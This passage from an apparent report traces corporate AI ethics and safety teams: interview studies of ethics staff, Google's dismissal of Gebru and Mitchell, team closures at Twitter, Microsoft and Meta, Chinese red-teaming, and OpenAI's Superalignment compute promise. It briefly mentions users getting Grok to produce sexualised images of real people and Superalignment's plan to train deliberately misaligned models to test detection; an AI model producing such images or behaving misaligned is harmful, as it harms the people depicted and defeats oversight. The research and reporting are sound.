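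*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021) found that AI ethics work was still informal in late 2019. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, from 19 organisations. Fourteen worked alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers by investigating models for bias before release. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had produced results.

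Bad publicity most often prompted managers to act. Staff learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out about a model. One person took screenshots of an algorithm's worst results and sent them to influential colleagues.

The usual measures of success hindered ethics work. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and revenue over short periods, and preventing harm improved none of these. Interviewees said it helped to have a channel for raising problems with management, to sit inside or close to product groups, and to have a way to hold teams to their promises. Formal processes could make matters worse if the company's incentives were so rigid that nobody gained by dealing with problems that staff had identified.

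Rakova and colleagues then presented their early results at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed what would help an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, to be able to veto AI systems, and wanted no other consideration to override that veto. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, and they were describing what they wanted rather than what any company had.

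Over the next two years, companies created job titles for this work. Rismani and Moon analysed 79 job advertisements from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people in such jobs. They sorted the jobs into seven occupations, including engineer, data scientist, manager, director and policy analyst. Their summary of the duties includes building tools to monitor models, testing for fairness, running ethics programmes and setting strategy, but does not mention a right to approve or stop a release.

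### Ethics staff as internal entrepreneurs

People in these jobs therefore had to rely mostly on persuasion. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) calls them "ethics entrepreneurs", adapting the sociologist DiMaggio's 1988 idea of the institutional entrepreneur, who tries to establish a new practice because it serves something they value. The entrepreneur names a failing in the organisation, argues that the new practice would fix it, and recruits allies until colleagues take the practice for granted. DiMaggio assumed that such people have sufficient resources, which ethics staff mostly lacked.

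Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on ethics or responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. One interviewee, whom they call Dave, would find out which person on a product team had the most influence before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Another, Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

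Engineers and product managers were mostly friendly to ethics staff. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened the launch date, which senior leaders had often set with investors in mind. Product teams also tended to consult ethics staff late, for example after training a model, when changing direction was expensive.

Ethics staff also struggled to produce the numbers expected of them. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to show that slowing users down would lose the company less money than not slowing them down. He never saw evidence that strong while he worked there. When ethics staff offered engineers a tool for comparing a model's accuracy across groups of people, the engineers reasonably asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could say. Frequent reorganisations also broke up relationships the staff relied on, and the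 same intern had three bosses in three months.

When no procedure requires anyone to raise a problem, doing so is left to individual employees. Ali and colleagues call this the individualisation of risk, because an employee takes the personal risk of acting on the company's public commitment. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at one company, left after realising that if a serious problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Even a milder objection could harm a career, since promotion depended on launches and product metrics. Interviewees thought the danger was greatest for people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

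Almost all of this evidence comes from ethics staff, but Ali and colleagues also heard from a few people outside the ethics teams. A director at a large company told them he had never needed the fairness team, because each team had its own standards and ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised his company's algorithms in his line of business for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six replies are too few to generalise from, but if they are typical, many product managers were unaware of the ethics team rather than overruling it.

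### Finding a product team that will cooperate

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 participants between February and July 2023. By then, some companies had had time to build proper procedures. The participants came from eight companies, half from social media firms and half from firms selling to businesses. Five of the companies had between 80,000 and 300,000 employees, and three had between 300 and 3,000. The researchers left out lawyers, policy staff and pure researchers because they wanted the people closest to the products.

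One participant's team had engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. The teams that let ethics staff in were often those where somebody happened to care about fairness and had time to answer questions. Ethics staff therefore spent many hours getting to know people, running workshops and giving talks about famous failures, partly to learn what other teams were building. Some of that effort went to teams that turned out to have no time or interest.

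When ethics reviews are voluntary, the riskiest product may get the least attention, because a manager who volunteers for a review is probably already more careful than one who avoids it. Ethics staff tried to correct for this by targeting models that fed many other systems, or parts of a platform that huge numbers of people used, so that one fix would reach further. They also took on small, easy problems in obscure products, where they could try out a method without much risk. They helped in emergencies too, which showed executives why the team existed.

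Once ethics staff had some successes, they tried to depend less on goodwill. They assigned a contact person to each product team, wrote working agreements and set shared performance targets. Some introduced an optional review before release. One participant recalled that staff were at first "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. The review later became compulsory, with support from senior leaders.

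### What becomes routine

At the companies with the most developed practices, product teams expected an ethics review just as they expected privacy, accessibility and security reviews. The review had several checkpoints, and named people approved each stage. Product teams had to submit a risk assessment, performance and fairness results, and comparisons with standard tests. Ethics staff then decided which changes had to come before release and which could wait. Some senior leaders read these documents closely, asked how teams had chosen their criteria and pointed out data that looked cherry-picked. This scrutiny went beyond the ritual inspection that Meyer and Rowan expected.

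Ethics staff also used documentation to find out which models their company was using. At some companies, nobody had a full list, and sometimes the people who had built a model had left and nobody else fully understood it. Ethics staff surveyed the engineers or built software to record each model's data, purpose and owner. They could then rank models by risk, instead of relying on friends on other teams to tell them about individual models.

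Ethics staff built a measure for one product, checked that it worked there, and then turned it into a tool other teams could run themselves. The most successful tools ended up inside systems that engineers already used. Technology companies routinely test a change by showing two versions to different users and comparing the results. When ethics staff added a fairness measure to the testing system, engineers saw it next to the business figures without having to ask for it.

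Staff often had to rework academic methods before using them. Much fairness research assumes that a company knows its users' race or sex, but many companies don't. One social media team instead measured how unequal the experience was across individual users, hoping that reducing this inequality would also reduce the gaps between groups. This was a sensible workaround, but overall inequality could fall while one small group remained badly served.

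### Why decisions often stay the same

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. One participant said of a fairness measure that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." A product team may lose a feature or a month to fixing a problem, but it loses nothing when the problem is only measured.

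Staff could not always measure the systems properly. One product team did not give them access to a version that matched what customers would use, so they had to write programs to collect the system's output from outside. Some teams kept launch dates secret. When a problem became embarrassing, product teams tended to choose the quickest fix. Before public demonstrations of upcoming products, one company introduced a list of blocked terms that broke some of its other systems. Participants at different companies also said that staff had already known about some of the faults that made the news after generative AI launches, but their companies had not made fixing them a priority.

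Many ethics staff accepted this division of labour. They saw their job as supplying accurate information, and several thought that product managers, who also had to consider cost and usefulness, should make the final decision. This argument has some merit, because an ethics team that isn't held responsible when a product fails can be too cautious. Some participants also believed that a company learns more from watching how people use a product than from trying to predict every harm beforehand. But product managers don't bear the harm their products cause, and they have quarterly targets to meet.

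Dependence on executives also made the staff cautious. Several participants were laid off before or after the interviews. At one company, managers laid off a senior full-time ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work, returning to the arrangement that Rakova and colleagues found in 2019.

In at least some of these companies, lawyers had the power to refuse, which ethics staff lacked. One participant explained that if a single lawyer said regulation required something, it would not matter how much executives disagreed. Ethics staff got their way by persuading lawyers that a problem was a legal one.

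### Minimum viable ethics

Ahlawat and colleagues describe what ethics staff could achieve as "minimum viable ethics", meaning the part of ethics that a company will act on because it also serves some other purpose. The phrase is adapted from "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release.

Three arguments worked for ethics staff. The first was that a law required the change or soon would. The second was that the change improved the product, since customers dislike a chatbot that makes things up or insults them. The third, used during a scandal or a tense election, was that the company needed to limit the damage. For a few weeks at such times, product teams would let staff change almost anything. Some staff kept part of what they gained this way, and one engineer's emergency measure for sensitive content became a permanent project.

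Companies usually did not act on a problem that fitted none of these arguments. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get the work going when there was no near-term legal risk and fairness clearly hurt the product's results. As teams moved towards legal compliance, work on explaining decisions to users and giving them more control lost resources. Work on harms to small groups was also hard to justify, because the product argument depends on how many users benefit. One engineer wanted to promote better local community content, but the product team objected that there was too little of it to affect the team's main targets.

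The arguments could also push companies towards the wrong remedy. Blocking any output that mentions certain identities lowers the risk of an offensive result but also removes those groups from the product. At another company, executives wanted to reduce all political and civic content because it entertained users less, until an integrity team pointed out that some of it had social value.

Before one generative AI launch, an applied scientist's ethics team assessed how people might misuse the product and asked to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw that function as an exciting selling point. After some argument, they compromised. The product team kept the disputed function as it was but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

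The ethics team changed the release, which counts as influence under the last of the five questions for telling a substantive role from a ceremonial one. But it got its way only on the parts that mattered less to sales, not on the part it had singled out as open to misuse. None of the three arguments helped much there. The team could hardly present removing a selling point as a quality improvement, no scandal had happened yet, and there was no clear legal ban, which would probably have settled the matter.

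An outsider reading a list of the product's protections would see several recommendations the company adopted but might never learn of the one it rejected. The product team may have been right, however, since Ahlawat and colleagues do not report whether anyone later misused the function.

The same scientist described joining a high-priority launch with three months to go and being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

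### Whether things improved after 2023

Deng and colleagues cover studies published up to August 2025 and find progress. In papers from 2023 onwards, more companies routinely test for fairness, and some include good documentation in employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, when they said the industry now took AI ethics more seriously.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the latest, report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, so this assessment comes partly from within the industry. Both findings can be true because a company can hire more ethics staff and write better procedures while still making launch decisions as before. That is what one would expect if the role had become an established part of companies without gaining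 much influence.

The review also reports that, in more than 120 papers, even people assigned to the work often lacked the necessary training. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. In Abbott's terms, specialists who can't explain the measures they use have a weak claim to jurisdiction.

### Red-teaming as the last step before launch

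Red-teaming is closer to the work of safety staff at frontier developers, because the testers try to make a system fail. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work on generative AI or were closely involved in it. Ten worked for technology companies, including two at firms that test other companies' systems. Five were university researchers, and two worked on government projects. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had been doing the work for less than a year.

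Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after engineers had built the software, and in four cases it came just before the public release. By then the company had spent its money, so a serious finding meant expensive rework. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, the boss was hinting that the testers should let the engineers defending the system (the "blue team") win. Another group got into a weather-forecasting system through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it was part of the basic design. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

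Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies tolerate measurement because it demands little of product teams. At these Chinese companies, managers tried to limit the testing itself when it seemed likely to reveal a fault too expensive to fix. A report on such testing would look reassuring because the testers had stopped looking for faults.

Other tests were too narrow from the start. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A company can pass this test and still release a system that misleads or endangers people without using any listed term, which is a simple example of means–ends decoupling. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would aim to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators were then unlikely to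 single it out.

The testers also had little standing. One project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological help to testers who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output. One woman said managers had gradually moved the pornographic material to female testers after men complained or left.

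These results may not apply to the largest American developers. The keyword lists reflect Chinese content rules, and most of these testers had much less experience than a specialist at a frontier developer would. But late testing creates the same problem anywhere, because the more a company has spent on a design, the less it will want to hear that it is wrong.

### Who is missing from the interviews

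As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable interview study of safety staff at frontier developers. Such a study would be hard to do. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Each frontier developer also has so few safety specialists that colleagues might recognise who gave an anonymous quotation.

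Researchers found interviewees through LinkedIn, personal contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees, so the sample was not random. Earlier interviewees may well know people with similar experiences. It is hard to say how this biases the results, because people with grievances may be keener to talk than contented ones, but those with the most damaging stories may be too frightened. Anonymity made candour possible, but because Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately did not reveal which participants worked at which company, readers can't tell whether one of the eight companies was much better than the rest.

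Staff who work on catastrophic risks may have a harder time than the ethics staff did. Customers don't see the attacks that a safeguard prevents, so it is hard to present the safeguard as a product improvement. Waiting for a crisis to show that the work is needed is also a much worse strategy when the crisis could kill large numbers of people.

Other differences favour AI safety staff. Ahlawat and colleagues finished their interviews in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework. Staff at a company with such a framework can point to a written promise about specific dangers, which most ethics principles did not contain. Some alignment researchers also train the models themselves, so they can fix certain problems without asking a product team.

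A company could measure how much influence its safety staff have without interviewing anyone. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often the company approves a product change that pushes a fairness measure past its limit. A frontier developer could do the same for its capability tests by recording each time the testers advised against a release and what the executives then did.

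## Google's Ethical AI group and the ethics teams closed from 2020 to 2023

Emails from both sides of the dispute at Google in late 2020 became public. They provide better evidence than anonymous interviews, which can't be used to trace a dispute at a named company from beginning to end.

### A research team that had to persuade

Margaret Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft in 2016 to work on fairness in machine learning. The Ethical AI team began the next year, when two colleagues asked her to be their manager, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, told Bloomberg that it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because of Google's generosity. Timnit Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She had helped show that commercial face-analysis software often misclassified the sex of Black women.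 By 2020 the team had about 12 people, and its two leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a senior manager in the research organisation Jeff Dean ran.

The team's main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted to change products. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that she sometimes wrote code for product teams herself because Google did not regularly assign engineers to this work. After a quiet conversation with one engineer, Gmail's suggested replies stopped assuming that an engineer was a "he". The cloud division adopted the team's "model cards", short documents on where an algorithm works well and where it fails. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, which left potential revenue to Microsoft and Amazon.

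These were real changes, but no product team needed the group's approval. Gebru told Bloomberg that when persuasion failed, the team would sometimes publish a paper, wait for it to attract attention outside Google, and use that attention to change things inside. Much of the team's influence therefore depended on whoever controlled publication.

### What the researchers could publish

Google reviewed every paper that its researchers sent to an outside conference or journal, partly to protect trade secrets. In 2020 it added another review, requiring researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain topics, including face analysis and bias in Google's own services, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). In at least three cases Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative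 light. One manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and they removed every reference to Google products from their paper.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that public relations and policy staff had also watered down her team's earlier results. In the spring of 2020, she wanted to use a public dataset from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, to study whether pedestrians' skin tone affected how well the technology detected them. Her group could go ahead only after months of meetings. Waymo said it wanted to be sure any conclusions were reliable.

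### The paper on language models

In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's. That month she began a paper on the subject with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* surveyed known problems, such as the energy used in training and the biased text in datasets too large for anyone to check. It contained no new experiments, but it mentioned BERT, a model that Google already used in its search engine, more than a dozen times.

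Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7, and Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. Six weeks later, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google Research, told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names by November 27. Kacholia would not say who had objected. Bengio had been told to read Gebru a document listing the paper's faults, but not to send it to her. By her account, the document described the paper as casual and too bleak, and suggested no specific edits. She wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm the retraction.

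On December 1 Gebru offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and created a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise she would leave after she had time to prepare her team. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women in AI research, urging them to stop writing diversity documents because nobody was accountable for the results. The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of the mailing list email as conduct unfit for a Google manager.

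Google says Gebru resigned, but she says it fired her. She had offered to leave on a date to be agreed, and Google chose the date without her. Vice reports that California law treats this as a dismissal.

### Which rules Google applied

Dean set out the company's case in an email to staff, reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. A group from several departments then found that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Dean called this second review part of the regular process.

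Google often let people break its two-week rule. Vice cites a letter in which Google employees, using internal data, said that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. Several researchers told Bloomberg that enforcement was uneven. The blog post *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?* points out that Dean and Gebru agree that this paper passed internal review and that Google later reversed the approval.

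Google faulted the authors under a written rule that it rarely enforced, but it is less clear which rule governed the reversal that stopped the paper. Reuters could not establish whether the paper went through the "sensitive topics" procedure, and Gebru said she had never seen the process Google used. Bloomberg reported that Dean conceded in February 2021 that the review system had too many intersecting parts and that staff could not always tell what counted as sensitive.

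Dean's criticisms of the content had some merit, because a survey of problems should mention attempts to solve them. But authors normally deal with missing citations by adding them, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Google's argument about Gebru's conduct was stronger. She had put conditions on staying, and as a manager she had told hundreds of colleagues that the company's diversity work was pointless. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was far outside the norm, and the company said managers had withheld details for fear that she would spread them. None of this explains the order to retract the paper, which came almost two weeks before either email.

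Most of the detailed chronology comes from Gebru and her colleagues. Dean declined an interview with Bloomberg, and it is still not publicly known who first decided that the paper had to be withdrawn.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the new division

The remaining team members wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reinstate Gebru and, as Fortune (2020) reported, to take Kacholia out of their reporting line. Mitchell ran a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January 2021 Google locked her out, telling Fortune (2021) that her account had copied thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts. It fired her on February 19. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers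 said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

Both accounts could be accurate. Mitchell may have broken an ordinary security rule to preserve evidence of discrimination. Google had a stronger case here than with Gebru because most companies forbid such copying, but outsiders cannot judge how sensitive the files were.

The day before the dismissal, Google placed most of its responsible-AI staff under Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president who reported to Dean. Dean also gave lawyers a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research. In May 2021 Croak announced plans to double the staff to 200. A year later, former members told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress, and Google declined to give numbers (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022).

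Tulsee Doshi, the new division's head of product, said that the merger had given it a clearer mission and closer links with other teams. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the division, said that product groups still did not have to get an ethics review. Some groups asked for one anyway, notably YouTube and Safe Search, which heard from users when something went wrong. The division was more visible than Mitchell's small team but had no more power to refuse, and lawyers now had more say in what it published.

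### Closures at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Google reorganised its ethics staff after a public fight. Three other companies closed teams over the next few years, mainly citing cost or speed.

Twitter's team was called META, short for Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability. Rumman Chowdhury, an engineering director, led it, and it had moved out of the research department to work alongside product teams, according to TechPoint. Twitter stopped using its photo-cropping software after the team found evidence of racial bias in it. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed all but one member of the team, Gizmodo (2022) reported. The company said its wider layoffs, which were expected to affect about half of its roughly 7,500 employees, were necessary for its finances. It did not say whether anyone would continue the team's work.

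Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was part of the company's AI organisation, under John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the team shrank from about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020 to about seven in October 2022 and none in March 2023. Microsoft told the Financial Times that the team had fewer than ten members, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, but the company had already transferred most of the team by then. In a recording of a meeting that October, Montgomery said that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. He told staff that the team was not going away but "evolving", and that product teams would take on more of the work. Five months later he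 closed it during layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

In September 2022 Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, a group of about two dozen people that had looked for potential harms in new products since 2018. Fortune (2022) linked the decision to cost-cutting and reported that most members would get other roles. In November 2023 Meta broke up a separate Responsible AI team, whose size is unclear. The team had been part of the company's Social Impact organisation since a reshuffle in 2022 and had already lost people to layoffs. Verdict reported that most of the remaining staff joined the group building generative AI products and the rest went to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the change would let Meta expand its work on responsible development.

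### Whether closing a team ends its work

Microsoft is the best test case because it closed its Ethics and Society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI. The office wrote company-wide rules, and the team showed designers what those rules meant for a particular product. One former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team also wrote rules where none existed and ran a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might cause harm.

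Microsoft kept its policy function but lost a central group that turned policy into design. The company replied that product teams would do this work themselves and that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. The idea has some merit, since the ethics staff whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed had wanted to be near product groups. But someone who joins a product team usually answers to the manager whose launch they might need to delay, and has fewer colleagues to back them up.

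Even before Microsoft closed the team, its members could only advise and had no veto. In 2022 they warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, a tool built on OpenAI's technology, could imitate living artists so well that people could hardly tell the copies from the originals. They proposed blocking artists' names from prompts and creating a marketplace for the artists' work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in test countries, while Microsoft says it modified the tool in response to the memo.

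At Meta, the work may have continued under product managers, but outsiders have little way to check. Twitter is the clearest case of the work ending when the team did, since the company dismissed nearly everyone on the team and named no successor.

### From "ethics" to "safety"

Microsoft closed Ethics and Society in the same month that Musk and other prominent figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, as *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) noted. Public attention was moving from biased products to the dangers of the models themselves. Governments adopted the word "safety", and companies used it in their responses. In October 2023, a month before it broke up its Responsible AI team, Meta sent the British government a response for the AI Safety Summit that described model evaluations and red-teaming (summarised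 in Meta, 2023).

Companies had never used titles consistently. Some of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed belonged to "Trust and Safety" or "civic integrity" teams. Safety research grew as ethics work shrank, but companies did not simply rename the same people, since OpenAI and DeepMind had employed safety researchers well before 2020.

The label "safety" also had a political advantage over "ethics". Chowdhury, in remarks quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), complained that people saw ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when the teams were doing scientific work. Testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon attracts less of that suspicion.

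In Abbott's terms, the new word changed the diagnosis and who was qualified to make it. Machine-learning researchers, biologists and security specialists could claim to judge whether a model had a dangerous capability, but the sociologists and anthropologists whom Mitchell and Gebru had lobbied to hire had a weaker claim. Discrimination and artists' livelihoods still fit the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, but staff who worked on these subjects now had to argue that they counted as safety, or leave them to lawyers and product managers.

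Safety staff could also point to the capability thresholds in their company's framework. A threshold is much harder to write for Gebru's question of whether language models were getting too big. The safety staff's authority was therefore narrower but potentially stronger, if executives kept to the framework.

### What became of the work by 2026

In April 2024 Pichai moved the responsible-AI teams in Google's research division to Google DeepMind, which has its own safety bodies, to bring them closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility staff went to the company's central Trust and Safety team. The move put the successors of Mitchell's group inside the organisation that trains Google's most capable models, which should give them earlier access to those models but makes them less independent of the organisation's goals.

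Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI continued after the company closed the team that had interpreted its rules. Microsoft reported in May 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time, and it published another progress report in 2025. Those figures suggest that Microsoft did not abandon the work in 2023, but they don't measure how often anyone stopped or changed a launch.

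Meta reorganised again in May 2025, splitting a large AI organisation into smaller teams and hoping to develop products faster, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). That month NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in new features, though Meta said people would still assess new and complex problems. If routine reviews are automated, the remaining staff's influence will depend heavily on who decides which cases are complex.

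Twitter, now called X, does not appear to have rebuilt its team. Musk's AI company xAI bought the platform in March 2025. In January 2026 British and European regulators opened investigations after users got xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people. Chowdhury's team had been responsible for checking the platform's algorithms for harm, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the images.

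## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its successors

OpenAI's Superalignment team began in a much stronger position than the ethics teams at Google, Microsoft and Twitter, which had few allies among the people who ran their companies. OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023, and promised it a large amount of computing power. One of its two leaders was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The other, Jan Leike, had run OpenAI's existing alignment team. Most of that team moved with him, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI closed Superalignment less than eleven months after announcing it.

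### What the team set out to do

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that training models on people's judgements will stop working for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the people judging it. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and wanted to solve the main technical problems in four years.

The team planned to build an "automated alignment researcher", an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. OpenAI could then run it on vast amounts of computing power and have it work out how to align more capable systems. To trust the automated researcher, the team needed a way to train it on tasks too hard for people to grade. The team might use other AI systems to help with the grading, or learn to predict how a model extends what people have taught it to tasks they can't check. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour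 and for warning signs in the model's internal computations. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods caught them.

That month, Leike described the division of labour in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AXRP podcast. He expected the wider field of machine learning to automate the design and running of experiments without his team's help. The Superalignment team would concentrate on automating harder judgements, such as what to study next after finishing a paper.

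None of this gave the team a say over products. OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to judge the team by how many launches it delayed. Fairer measures are whether it got the resources OpenAI had promised and whether it survived a dispute with management.

### Why computing power mattered so much

Experiments in this field usually involve training or running a large model on graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips used for AI. Results from a small model may not hold for a large one, so researchers have to use large models to test whether a method keeps working as models grow. The Superalignment plan required especially large amounts of computing power because it involved running AI graders, training deliberately misaligned models, and running an automated researcher, itself a large model.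 A team short of computing power may be unable to test its ideas even if it hires more people.

OpenAI also needed the same chips to train its next product and serve its customers, so each allocation to Superalignment visibly left fewer for some other group. Ethics staff at other companies mostly asked product teams for time and attention, which are hard to measure, but a researcher at OpenAI could compare the number of GPUs promised with the number delivered.

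OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike tweeted at the time that 20% was not a small amount, but the wording of OpenAI's promise left much open.

The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and nothing the company acquired later. In the announcement, OpenAI did not give the total or say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

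The schedule was also unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a person familiar with the team says nobody ever explained how to spread the 20% over the four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units every year, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the last. A team that got 1 unit in its first year would be 19 units short under the first interpretation but on schedule under the last.

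The announcement also left unclear who would receive the computing power. Its opening paragraph introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, as a single effort. But further down, OpenAI dedicated the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

OpenAI also didn't name anyone who could enforce its promise of computing power. It had said that a solution to the scientific problem would need evidence that convinced the machine-learning and safety communities, but it set no date for reporting on the computing power and named no auditor. If Leike thought his team was getting too little, he had to take it up with the executives who set the budget.

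### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and the team got far less than that share in the regular allocation. Between reviews, researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but executives routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. A member of the team also told TechCrunch, in a report relayed by OODA Loop, that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

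Kahn's sources disagreed about when the chip shortages began. One said they began at the very start, while five said they got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehired him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted to fire him. He later said he regretted the vote, left the board and never returned to work, though he formally left the company only six months later. Without him, the team had no one with enough influence to win arguments over chips.

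If that source is right, OpenAI underfunded the team even while a co-founder led it, but if the other five are right, the team's resources depended on how well Sutskever got on with Altman. Either way, the public promise got the team little that it could not have got through ordinary lobbying.

The evidence has some gaps. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. In its exit agreements, OpenAI threatened to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said this term had embarrassed him and that the company would remove it. No budget documents are public, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It is also unknown how often executives refused other research groups. Chips were scarce across the industry, so the refusals alone do not show that anyone singled out Superalignment. But a guaranteed share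 is most valuable in a shortage, and Superalignment did not have one if it had to compete for chips like every other team.

In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI how it would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it would not, what percentage it was using. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company rather than a single team. Altman repeated this in an August 1 post quoted by NDTV, promising at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". He did not mention that the 20% was measured against the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so a reader could easily think he meant a fifth of the company's total.

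OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its 2023 announcement, which listed work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models separately from the alignment of superintelligence. If all safety work counts towards the 20%, the company could meet much of its promise with work it was already doing, including tests and filters that its products needed anyway.

OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, or anything near it, while the team existed. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its 2023 promise. On the loosest interpretation, it has until July 2027 to use the computing power and may use it for almost any safety work. But the researchers whom OpenAI invited to apply in the same announcement are unlikely to have understood the promise that way. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would settle the question. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds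 about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a figure OpenAI gave in August 2026, but that figure is for monitoring and is unrelated to the promise.

### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

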